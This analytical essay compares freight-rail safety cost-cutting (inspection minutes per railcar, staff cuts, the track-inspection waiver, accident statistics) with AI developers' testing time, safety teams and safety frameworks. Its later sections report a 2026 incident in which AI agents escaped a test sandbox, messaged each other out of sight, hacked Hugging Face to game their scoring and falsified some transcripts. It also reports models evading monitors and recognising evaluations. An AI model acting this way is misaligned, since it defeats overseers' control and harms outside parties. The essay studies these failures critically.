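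According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large training run on August 28 and confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. Whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt development depends on what "specified" means. It had set stricter internal requirements before restarting the run, which arguably satisfies the wording. But it had not yet published a new framework with a standard for Critical models, so outsiders had no standard to compare its safeguards against.

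OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. The 2025 framework doesn't set a pass mark for such tests, and Astra had other layers of protection, so it is hard to know whether 91.5 percent was enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers instructed it to. The company's leaders make the final decision on whether such safeguards are sufficient.

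### What the law requires

Until recently, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on companies that sign it. Publication makes it easier to notice when a company weakens a commitment, and breaking a commitment can now be a legal violation. But companies still decide most of what their frameworks say, and Gallagher finds nothing in the rules that prevents them from weakening a commitment that has become inconvenient.

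The penalties are also small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about that much every eight minutes. Bad publicity from a fine could still hurt a developer, but the amount alone would rarely justify delaying a major release.

Companies can also limit their legal exposure by writing a separate document to comply with the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and without binding safeguards. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the California law and the EU code and includes a process for changing the framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Separating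 the two is reasonable, because a company may make more ambitious promises if failing to keep them won't bring a fine. But it also means that a company may be able to violate its more detailed policy without breaking the law.

Railroads can also relax their own stricter rules, but the Federal Railroad Administration sets the minimum standards they must meet, while AI developers largely set their own minimum. Gallagher would prefer a system closer to the one in accounting, where an expert body sets standards under a federal regulator's supervision. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to know which safeguards to require. The existing state laws may not last. In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

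## Staff numbers and the time allowed for checks

A company can keep all its safety rules and still check less, by employing fewer people to follow them or giving those people less time. Such cuts are harder to judge than a rewritten rule, because a few people with good tools may find more faults than a larger workforce did, and some of the time cut may have been wasted.

### Railroad jobs

Employment at the Class I railroads fell by 28 percent between 2011 and 2021, from nearly 159,000 people to just under 115,000, according to GAO. Because the railroads also carried about 11 percent less freight, the number of employees per ton-mile fell by less, roughly 19 percent. The deepest cuts, almost 40 percent, were among the staff who maintain equipment, including the carmen who inspect railcars. The number of train crew employees fell by 27 percent, and the number of workers who maintain track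 and structures fell by 21.5 percent.

Some of the equipment jobs probably disappeared because there was less work to do. The railroads owned or leased 32 percent fewer railcars in 2021 than in 2011, and some of them told GAO that customers now own and maintain more of the cars. But a railroad has to check every car in a departing train, whoever owns it, so these changes explain a fall in repair work better than a fall in inspection.

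CSX and Norfolk Southern each cut 39 percent of their workforce, while BNSF, the only Class I railroad without PSR, cut 9 percent. The gap suggests that PSR deepened the cuts, although CSX had begun cutting before it adopted PSR. Yet the US workforces of Canadian National and Kansas City Southern stayed level or grew slightly under PSR. Norfolk Southern later reversed some of its cuts, and by spring 2023 it had 1,500 more employees than a year before and had reopened some idle yards, according to *‘Hurry up and get it done’*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business.

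CSX's average rail workforce fell from 21,300 to 20,063 in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its freight volume rose 6 percent, according to figures that the carmen's union took from the company's report (TCU, 2026). In September, the track workers' union said that CSX would eliminate 165 maintenance jobs and furlough up to 1,062 people (Fields, 2026, *CSX union warns of major maintenance workforce cuts*). About 900 of the furloughs affected gangs that the union expected to return in late February, so much of the cut may be seasonal. But the union also said that one location, responsible for 142 miles of main line and several yards, could go from 12 workers to 4, which would raise the main line per worker from about 12 miles to about 36.

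CSX replied that "required inspections, maintenance and infrastructure renewal work will continue". Both sides could be right, because four people might complete every inspection the law requires and still have little time for small repairs or a second look at a doubtful piece of track. The union also says CSX had just reported record quarterly revenue, so the company wasn't short of cash.

### Minutes per railcar

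A carman walks along both sides of a train and is supposed to check at least 90 points on each side of every car. In 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) studied how long this takes at all the Class I railroads, and Arouca (2024), the legislative director of TCU, attached the study to his testimony to Congress. Checks averaged 1 minute 38 seconds per car while a federal inspector watched, but the railroads' records showed about 44 seconds when no inspector was there (Funk, 2024, *Hearing into disastrous Norfolk Southern derailment in Ohio*).

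One person would need 7.5 hours to check a 150-car train at three minutes per car, about four hours at the speed FRA observed, and less than two hours at the speed in the records. Because the recorded checks were faster than the ones FRA watched, FRA's observations probably overstate how long normal checks take. A Union Pacific carman described a similar pattern in union testimony on the website of the House Transportation Committee Democrats. He said that managers allowed four hours and four carmen for a job when FRA was on the property, and went back to "business as usual" when it left. His yard had gone from 74 carmen on duty in 2018 to 24.

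Company documents also point to about a minute per car. The same testimony lists a Norfolk Southern measure that allows 1.1 minutes per car on arriving trains, a memo to foremen at a Union Pacific yard in Chicago, and a written admission by CSX in response to an employee's pay claim. Norfolk Southern told the Journal in 2023 that its crews took two minutes per car on average. It had found in a study that experienced crews took one minute, and it made that the guideline for all crews. As the company described it, the study measured how long the checks took, which doesn't establish how many defects the crews missed.

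In November 2024, Norfolk Southern told employees to spend no more than a minute inspecting each car. It said this was the industry standard and that it had no plans to discipline anyone for taking longer, according to BLET's *Norfolk Southern rule that rail cars be inspected* (2024). The instruction came soon after the company appointed a new chief executive, according to Transport Topics' *Norfolk Southern’s One-Minute Inspection Rule Sparks Concern*. Norfolk Southern had earlier said that repairs fell outside the standard inspection time, so a carman who found a defect could stop to deal with it, though this helps only if a minute is long enough to find the defect.

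The evidence for how long checks used to take is weaker. In his testimony, Arouca repeated a union warning from 2022 that they used to take three minutes. But Transportation Today reports that he has also described three minutes as the minimum average the union thinks a proper inspection needs, so the figure may partly reflect what the union wants. A retired Norfolk Southern employee told the Journal that inspectors once had five to eight minutes, but he drove locomotives rather than inspecting cars. FRA's safety chief, Karl Alexy, said railroads might be shortening checks informally, which would leave few documents behind. It is fairly well established that checks now take one to two minutes, and often less. They plausibly used to take three, but nobody seems to have timed them in the same way before the job cuts.

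Different staff may also be doing the checks. FRA lets railroads use anyone who has shown that they know how to inspect a car, and employees and inspectors told GAO that conductors now regularly inspect cars in place of carmen. FRA officials thought conductors might find fewer problems because they have less training. A union representative said one railroad had also cut classroom training for new conductors and engineers from 18 weeks to 6.

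### What a substitute has to catch

A shorter or cheaper check makes a railroad less safe if it misses faults that the old check caught. The best test is therefore whether the company, before ending the old check, showed that the new one catches the same faults. It can show this by running both checks on the same equipment for a while and comparing the faults they find.

Comparing only the total number of faults found can be misleading. Suppose a stretch of track has 100 faults. Inspectors find 50, a machine finds 70, and 40 of these are the same faults. The machine finds more, but if the railroad sends the inspectors home, it will miss 10 faults that it used to find. How much this matters depends on whether those 10 are all trivial or include one that could derail a train.

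Norfolk Southern's one-minute guideline fails this test by the company's own account, because the company cited no comparison of what crews found in one minute with what they found in two. A railroad could run such a comparison quite cheaply by putting known defects on parked cars and having crews inspect them at different speeds.

The railroads have a better case for trackside detectors. BNSF found brake defects ten times as effectively with wheel-temperature detectors as with visual checks in yards, and Union Pacific's detectors found three times as many as its carmen did, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. This is strong evidence about brakes, but not about defects such as cracked couplers, which wheel-temperature detectors aren't designed to find.

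Detectors can also miss defects. In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, and released toxic chemicals because trackside sensors didn't detect an overheating wheel bearing in time. The railroad had not inspected the car since picking it up in St. Louis, although the car had passed through several yards. The NTSB didn't say whether an inspection would have found the problem with the bearing.

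### Track sensors and the inspection waiver

The dispute over track inspection is the most thorough public argument about a substitute for human checks. Federal rules dating from 1971 require people to inspect busy main lines by eye twice a week. Railroads also use track geometry systems, in which lasers and cameras on a locomotive or railcar measure the distance between the rails and whether they are out of line. A railroad can run these systems as often as it likes but needs a waiver from FRA to cut the visual checks.

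FRA approved trials in 2018 and gave BNSF a waiver in 2021, but refused one to Norfolk Southern in 2022. A federal appeals court later ordered the agency to let BNSF expand its program, according to *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. A working group of FRA's advisory committee met 11 times to discuss the trials and ended in March 2024 without agreement.

In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, asked for a waiver for all its members. It wanted to cut visual checks from twice a week to twice a month, add monthly geometry runs, and allow up to 72 hours to deal with any faults found during them.

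The railroads argued that the machines were far better than people. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, BNSF said its combination of geometry runs and fewer visual checks found 4.54 defects per 100 miles over two years, whereas manual inspections found 0.01. But these were geometry defects, which the machines are designed to measure.

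The track workers' union countered that geometry systems look for only 6 of the 23 kinds of defect that visual inspectors must check for, according to Hrehor, in *How Big Rail’s Automation Gamble Could Cost Lives*. They can't see a rotting tie or a blocked drain, for example. The union also says that automated inspection can detect only 26 percent of all track defects, as quoted in Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). That figure probably refers to kinds of defect, since 6 out of 23 is 26 percent. It would be the share of actual defects only if every kind were equally common. More usefully, the union analyzed 1,284 main-line derailments over ten years and found that 725 of them, or 56 percent, had causes that a geometry system could not have detected, while the six kinds of defect that the systems do measure caused the other 44 percent.

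The trade group replied that the machines detect symptoms of hidden problems, since rails move out of line when the ties or stones beneath them fail. This is a reasonable argument for faults that develop slowly, but a cracked rail could stay in line until it breaks. Norfolk Southern gave a stronger reply, saying that during an 18-month trial, results had also improved for faults its machines couldn't detect, because inspectors had more time to look for them. If independent data confirmed this, it would answer most of the union's objection.

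The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on December 5, 2025. Its main conditions were:

- Railroads can cut visual checks to once a week, and must run a geometry system over the track at least once a month.
- They must act on the most serious geometry faults at once and on all the others within 24 hours.
- If a geometry run finds more than 2 faults per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 serious ones, the railroad must go back to the normal schedule of visual checks the following week, until the figures improve.
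- Railroads must report their inspections, defects and derailments every month, and FRA will publish the reports with its own analysis.
- The waiver lasts five years, and FRA can pause it for any railroad.

By the substitution test, this decision is better than the petition but still premature. Several railroads never cut visual checks below the legal minimum during the trials, so their trials couldn't show what happens when a railroad does. FRA had concluded that more geometry testing had "potential safety benefits", which is a reason to add machines but not necessarily to remove people. It chose weekly checks because they were the most common schedule in the trials, and said railroads should demonstrate that schedule widely before it considered further cuts. In effect, the agency is using working track to run the missing test of fewer visual checks, with a rule for stopping it.

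The fault limits in the rule for stopping count only geometry measurements, though, so more rotting ties wouldn't restore the second weekly check unless they also moved the rails. A railroad can also average several lines together, so five lines of equal length could pass with an average of 2 faults per 100 miles even if one had 6 and the others had 1 each. The trade group argued that machines would find defects earlier, but FRA made it optional for railroads to collect data on whether they do.

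Less frequent checks also leave some faults in place longer. If only a person can see a fault, and the inspector notices it at the first check, it lasts an average of 1.75 days with evenly spaced checks twice a week and 3.5 days with weekly checks. Under the railroads' original proposal, it would have lasted more than a week.

CSX planned to use the waiver, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). *BMWED on CSX Cutting Track Workers While Reporting Record Profits*, from America's Work Force Union Podcast, says that human inspections at CSX fell by 40 percent in 90 days. The waiver allows a cut of up to half on the lines it covers, so a 40 percent drop is possible if CSX applied the waiver to most of its network. FRA's monthly reports should confirm or refute the figure.

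Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect near Altoona, Pennsylvania, on August 2, 2026, and two trains derailed there in the following three months. The company says it has kept all its visual checks in the area and uses the machines only in addition to them. If so, the derailments are not evidence against cutting visual checks. A perfect record there would not have been evidence for cutting them either, because FRA won't accept data from a railroad that hasn't cut its visual checks as proof that doing so is safe.

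### Days to test a model

At AI developers, the equivalent of minutes per railcar is the time testers get with a model before release. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one tester called this "reckless", and some researchers inside OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, and pointed to automated tools and tests on "near final" models.

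Outside testers described similar pressure in July 2026. Some said they were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They may not be able to use all of that time, because researchers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. If five groups shared a connection that could serve only one of them at full speed, a week's access would give each group less than a day and a half of full-speed testing.

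Both reports rely mainly on testers, who have an interest in getting more time, just as carmen have an interest in longer inspections. The Axios article includes no developer's defense of the shorter periods. The GPT-4 comparison may also exaggerate the change, because six months for one early model is a weak baseline. Still, people inside and outside OpenAI described the same trend more than a year apart, and in its reported reply the company explained how it tested but did not say that testers had as much time as before.

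The reply about automated tools could be a good one, because a program can send a model thousands of questions overnight, which no team of people could do. To pass the substitution test, OpenAI would need to test the same models with both its automated tools and skilled people who have plenty of time, and check whether the people found dangers that the tools missed. It would also need to repeat this as models improved, because a new ability can create a kind of danger that no existing test covers. The reply, as City AM reports it, mentions no such comparison.

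Automated testing has another problem that track sensors don't. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognize when they are being evaluated. Track doesn't change its behavior when a geometry car measures it, although people at a railroad can still change the result. The same track counts as having fewer faults at a lower speed limit, so FRA forbade railroads to lower the limit just before a geometry run and then restore it without doing any maintenance. With AI, the model might also behave differently during a test, so the test could miss a fault even after careful comparison with human testers. A model can probably recognize a fixed set of questions more easily than an inventive human tester.

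Good automated tests can also be expensive. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Larger tests also use more computing power, so a developer under cost pressure may be tempted to keep using an old test after it has become too easy for the models.

Testing "near final" models is easier to defend. Testers get a head start and may find a danger while the developer can still fix it cheaply. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the most important moment, because a misaligned model can cause harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. A developer that tested throughout training could need less time at the end, but it would have to check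 that the earlier results still held after the last changes before release.

### Why hours per model mislead

A railcar has much the same parts every year, so minutes per car are fairly comparable over time. AI developers, however, release models more often than they used to, and each new model may be able to do more. The table shows a hypothetical developer that increases its total testing but spreads it over more models and more dangers. A person-week is the work one person does in a week.

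| | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | 1 | 12 |
| Person-weeks of testing per model | 260 | 40 |
| Total person-weeks of testing | 260 | 480 |
| Dangers to test for | 4 | 12 |
| Total person-weeks per danger | 65 | 40 |
| Person-weeks per danger for each model | 65 | 3.3 |

Testing per model has fallen by 85 percent while total testing has risen by 85 percent, so a critic could truthfully report a decline and the developer an increase. Adjusted for the number of dangers, total testing has fallen by 38 percent.

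The right adjustment depends on how much the models differ. If 11 of the 12 releases are small updates, testers can reuse most of what they learned from the first release, and 40 person-weeks per danger is a fair measure. If each release brings important new abilities, 3.3 person-weeks is more accurate. Developers have an incentive to describe a release as a small update, as Google arguably did with Deep Think.

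Better tools also make staff time harder to interpret, since one person-week with good software may cover more than ten did before. A developer's report would be more informative if it listed which dangers were tested for, on which version of the model, and how many serious faults were found only after release. Railroads have a rough equivalent of that last figure in the East Palestine train, where more than a quarter of the cars had defects despite an earlier inspection.

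### Safety teams and computing power

Class I railroads must report their staff numbers by job type to a federal agency every quarter, and the agency publishes them. There seems to be no comparable series for AI developers, so outsiders have to use announcements and news reports to piece together trends in the number of safety staff and the share of computing power they get.

OpenAI made the best-known commitment in July 2023, when it promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team over the next four years. The team worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 and said it was integrating the work across its research groups. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

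Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk, because the promise covered a fixed amount and the company was growing quickly. If OpenAI's total computing power had tripled, 20 percent of the original amount would have been less than 7 percent of the new total. By contrast, OpenAI reported the computing used for its newer monitoring as a share of the computing used by the monitored models, so the amount rises with activity. This kind of figure is better for outsiders to follow, but it covers only one safeguard, not the whole safety budget.

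In October 2024, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team a year earlier and moved most of the members to its generative AI group. Closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce safety work. Specialists who work alongside the people building a model may learn about problems sooner and have more influence than a separate team would, but they may also end up spending most of their time on the product.

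The substitution test also applies to teams. Before closing a team, a company could list the team's tasks, such as testing for a particular danger or reviewing a release, and name who would do each one afterwards. Without such a list, even an exact count of safety staff would be hard to interpret. A researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety or product staff, so a company could double its reported safety workforce by changing job titles.

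## Accident rates, near misses and incident reports

Rulebooks, staff numbers and minutes per railcar describe what a company puts into safety, but the public cares more about the results. US railroads have reported their accidents to the government for decades, so if cost cutting had made freight trains much more dangerous, the increase should appear in those reports.

### Accident rates under PSR

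In 2022, Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) officials told GAO that the figures for 2011 to 2021 did not show conclusively whether the changes associated with PSR had affected safety. They had seen short-term increases in accidents at some locations but had found no statistically significant relationship between when a railroad adopted PSR and how many accidents it had. They couldn't separate the effects of PSR from those of other influences, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and didn't rule out finding a link later.

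A moderate effect would have been hard to detect. *The Relationship between Freight Train Length and the Risk of Derailment* (Madsen, Dillon and colleagues) counted 2,906 derailments of freight trains on main lines between 2013 and 2022. That is about 290 a year, or roughly 40 for each Class I railroad, ignoring smaller companies. A railroad that averages 40 a year will usually have between 28 and 52 in any given year by chance alone. Most of the studies of financial pressure in other industries found effects of around 5 to 15 percent, which here would mean two to six extra derailments per railroad each year.

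Some effects may also take years to appear. FRA officials said that a defect can take time to become bad enough to cause an accident. Some inspectors told GAO that they were seeing more of certain defects, such as broken wheels, and that railroads had put off maintenance. FRA assessed 60 percent more violations of the limits on working hours in 2021 than in 2011, though the rise may partly reflect more complaints from employees.

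The railroads generally told GAO that PSR had improved safety or made no difference overall. One said its derailments rose while it was introducing PSR, then fell below their earlier level once employees got used to the changes.

CSX's safety record also improved after a bad period that began in 2013, about four years before Harrison arrived. *CSX Transportation makes safety strides as injuries, accidents decline* (Stephens, 2019) reports that CSX hired an outside consultant and a chief safety officer in 2018, after federal regulators took notice. In the first half of 2019, while CSX was still using PSR, its injury rate was 29 percent lower than a year earlier and its train accident rate was 45 percent lower.

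Chance probably explains only part of CSX's improvement. Companies often improve a little by chance after a bad run, but CSX's train accidents were at their lowest level ever. CSX had identified the few causes behind most of its accidents. It inspected track more often and better, and said this had cut derailments caused by track faults by 85 percent. It also added 20 road foremen, who ride with engineers and coach them. One reader of Stephens's article commented that Harrison's managers had earlier eliminated the road foremen. If so, CSX was partly restoring a check it had cut. Its recovery is good evidence that a railroad can become safer under PSR, but CSX seems to have done so by spending more on checks.

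Safety across railroads has been improving for much longer, including in the decades after the industry's partial deregulation in 1980. The Association of American Railroads reports in *How Safe are Freight Railroads?* that since 2005 the train accident rate has fallen by about 40 percent and the rate of injuries and deaths among Class I employees has fallen by 54 percent. In 2025, the train accident rate fell by 14 percent and derailments reached a record low.

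Main-line accidents fell by only 2.8 percent that year, or 6.1 percent among Class I railroads. The overall rate depends heavily on accidents in yards and sidings, where trains usually move slowly. Only about a fifth of the roughly 14,000 derailments between 2013 and 2022 involved freight trains on main lines, where a derailment is more likely to be a disaster.

A long decline in the accident rate can also hide harm from cost cutting. A fall of 40 percent over 20 years is about 2.5 percent a year. If the rate would have fallen by 3.5 percent a year without cost cutting, the total fall would have been 51 percent. The railroads could then truthfully report steady progress even though their accident rate was about a fifth higher than it would have been without the cuts.

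### Longer trains

The best evidence of harm from PSR concerns train length. The trade group has argued that long trains have run safely for decades while the industry's safety record improved. Madsen and colleagues reply that the improvement doesn't show that length makes no difference, since other changes could have outweighed any added risk from longer trains.

Railroads report the length of trains that have accidents, but hardly any data exist on the length of trains that arrive safely. To fill this gap, Madsen and colleagues used crashes at road crossings where a driver had tried to beat the train. The driver can rarely see how long the train is, and a freight train of any length takes too long to stop, so the trains in these crashes should be close to a random sample of the trains on that line. If long trains make up half the trains in crossing crashes but 60 percent of the trains that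 derail, their odds of derailing are 1.5 times those of short trains.

The study compared 1,073 derailments with 1,585 crossing crashes in the same counties and years. Moving the same number of cars in 100-car trains instead of 50-car trains raised the odds of a derailment by 11 percent, even though it took half as many trains. With 200-car trains, the increase was 24 percent. A single 100-car train is therefore about 2.2 times as likely to derail as a 50-car train.

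The method would fail if train length affected which drivers try to beat the train. For example, drivers who often wait for two-mile trains may be more tempted to race them. Long trains would then appear too often in the crossing crashes, and the study would understate their danger. On the other hand, several railroads told GAO that running fewer trains leaves fewer chances for accidents in the towns they pass through, a benefit the study doesn't count.

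These results also mean that accidents per million train-miles, a common measure of railroad safety, can be unfair to a railroad that lengthens its trains. If a railroad replaced all its 50-car trains with 100-car trains, its derailments per train-mile would more than double, but its derailments per car moved would rise by only 11 percent.

### East Palestine and Baltimore

The train that derailed at East Palestine in February 2023 had 151 cars and was 9,300 feet long. Thirty-eight cars derailed, and more than 2,000 residents had to leave their homes. FRA counts this as one derailment in its database, the same as a yard derailment that does $12,000 in damage.

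The accident led to proposals to limit train length, but length is not an obvious cause of the overheated wheel bearing that derailed the train. The same cars have the same number of bearings whether a railroad runs them in one train or two. The railroad's failure to inspect the car on the way is a more plausible link between cost cutting and the accident, if an inspection would have found the fault.

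The death of a CSX trainee conductor in Baltimore on June 26, 2023, might seem to be a consequence of the operating rules the company changed in 2017. He was riding on the outside of the front railcar of a train while a locomotive pushed from behind. The cars jerked as the train slowed, and he fell in front of it. One of his feet was on a bar designed as a handhold, which was too close to the car for a boot to fit squarely. A 2014 study that the NTSB cites found that people on ladders were six times more likely to slip when their footing was restricted in this way.

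The trainee was approaching a road crossing, where CSX didn't allow employees to stand on the bottom step. The rule was meant to keep them above the height at which a road vehicle might hit them, but CSX hadn't told them which other parts of the car were unsafe to stand on. The NTSB cites a rulebook that took effect in June 2023 and doesn't trace the rule to the 2017 changes, which dealt with stepping on and off moving cars. Two other Class I railroads had the same rule. The rule is poor evidence of drift, also because it added a precaution, though one with a dangerous side effect.

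CSX's training is a better candidate for a safety gap caused by cost pressure. The railroad served container terminals in more than 30 cities, but its training center had no container car, and it sent the trainee into the field without checking that he could ride one safely. After the accident, CSX added a container car and extended the first phase of training from four weeks to five. The omission had presumably saved some money, but in its statement of probable cause the NTSB criticized both the rules and the training without mentioning cost.

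### How long it takes to notice a change

Serious accidents are so rare that a company can become twice as dangerous without anyone being able to tell for years. Suppose that a railroad has one serious accident a year on average, and that a regulator will investigate if it has four or more in a year. If accidents happen independently, the chance of exactly *k* accidents in a year when the average is *λ* is

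*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!

The chance that the alarm sounds in a given year is 1 minus the combined chances of zero, one, two and three accidents. At the old rate of one accident a year, that chance is about 2 percent, and any such alarm is false. If the true rate doubles to two a year, the chance is only about 14 percent, so it would take five years before the alarm was more likely than not to have sounded. Setting the alarm at three accidents would raise the chance of catching the change to 32 percent a year, but also raise the chance of a false alarm to 8 percent.

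The same change shows up much sooner in minor events, such as a car rolling a few feet when it shouldn't. If the railroad also has 100 of these a year and they double too, the annual count rises to 200.

| | Old rate | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents per year | 1 | 2 |
| Chance per year of four or more | 2% | 14% |
| Minor events per quarter | 25 | 50 |
| Chance per quarter of 39 or more | 0.6% | 95% |

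The alarm for minor events gives a false warning in about 2 percent of years, the same as the alarm for serious accidents, but it will almost certainly detect the doubling within three months.

This works only if people report the minor events. If the number of events doubles but staff under pressure report half the share they did before, the number of reports will stay the same and give no warning. FRA's accident database can't make up for the missing reports, because it includes derailments only when the damage exceeds a threshold, which was $11,500 at the time of Madsen and colleagues' study. If an employee finds a switch in the wrong position just before a train arrives, there is no damage to report.

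Minor events are also a useful warning only if they rise and fall with serious ones. The coal mines Gilje and Wittry studied had more minor violations as well as more deaths, so minor events would have been a useful warning there. But a railroad could prevent sprained ankles while neglecting its track. The most useful minor events are precursors, which share a cause with the accident a company wants to prevent.

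### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had several precursors, and OpenAI's staff saw some of them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The models could install software through an internal service that had internet access. Agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet through this service. The table lists the warnings described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

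| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| June 27 | After an alert, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test | The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 4–5 | The software service failed, and staff found that someone or something had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |

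By July 8, agents had regained internet access through a different weakness. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity, and on July 20 the two companies compared stolen passwords and realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

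These events resemble what Vaughan called structural secrecy. In June, the staff who investigated the alert knew that agents were using the service as a message board, but in early July, the leaders of the response did not understand what that meant. OpenAI also let work continue after three warnings and stopped it only after the damage had occurred.

OpenAI also failed to monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests. It already had monitors that read what models write as they work through a problem, and used them on most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. The same review found that agents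 had communicated without permission more and more often during a training run that helped produce the main model responsible. A steady rise in minor events like this can give early warning, but OpenAI found it only in retrospect.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's program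 did not check how the agents found their answers.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it look as if they had run a different command. Unlike a train, which can't edit its event recorder, an agent can falsify the record of its own actions, so even these small falsifications are a problem for anyone who relies on incident records.

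The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to 13. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's plans for fixing the problems were outside their scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

### OpenAI's response and the delay of Astra

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on July 20 and all work with the main model by July 25. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules might have changed what happened in June and early July.

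The break-in's contribution to the delay of Astra is less clear. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the break-in and that it was slowing the model's release because of Astra's own hacking abilities. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). But agents running on another model from the same family as Astra had taken control of some of OpenAI's own research systems on July 19, so concerns about the break-in and about Astra's abilities were probably related.

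The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development because of safety concerns, according to Fortune. The day after OpenAI announced the pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that there was no assurance the company would give itself enough time before moving ahead. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks later. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had changed several of the test results in the Astra announcement by the following evening. Those corrections may reflect haste, but they're weak evidence about how carefully OpenAI had tested the model for danger.

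### Whether cost pressure caused the break-in

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the break-in on a culture that "prioritises growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI's technical report gives more credit to the company's own alert on July 19, but both accounts imply that OpenAI noticed the attack days late.

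OpenAI's own timeline supports the charge that it missed warning signs, but the claim that it did so because it was pursuing growth is so far only an allegation. Two of its decisions do look hurried. It resumed hacking tests two days after finding that something had taken control of a central service, and it left the tests unmonitored. Leaving monitoring off probably saved money because monitoring uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, since it wanted to measure what the model could do, but that reason doesn't apply to monitors that only read the model's reasoning.

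But the same decisions could have come from overconfidence or poor communication. Staff resumed the tests thinking they had fixed the weaknesses, and the agents then found one that nobody had known about. To show that cost pressure was responsible, one would need to know why OpenAI hadn't extended monitoring to these tests, whether anyone had asked for it, and whether a deadline influenced the restart. METR's investigation didn't cover these questions, and OpenAI said it was reviewing its response process separately.

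METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The questions listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cover the model's behavior, its training and the developer's safeguards. An investigation of cost pressure would also have to examine budgets and schedules. The lawsuit might reveal some of that evidence.

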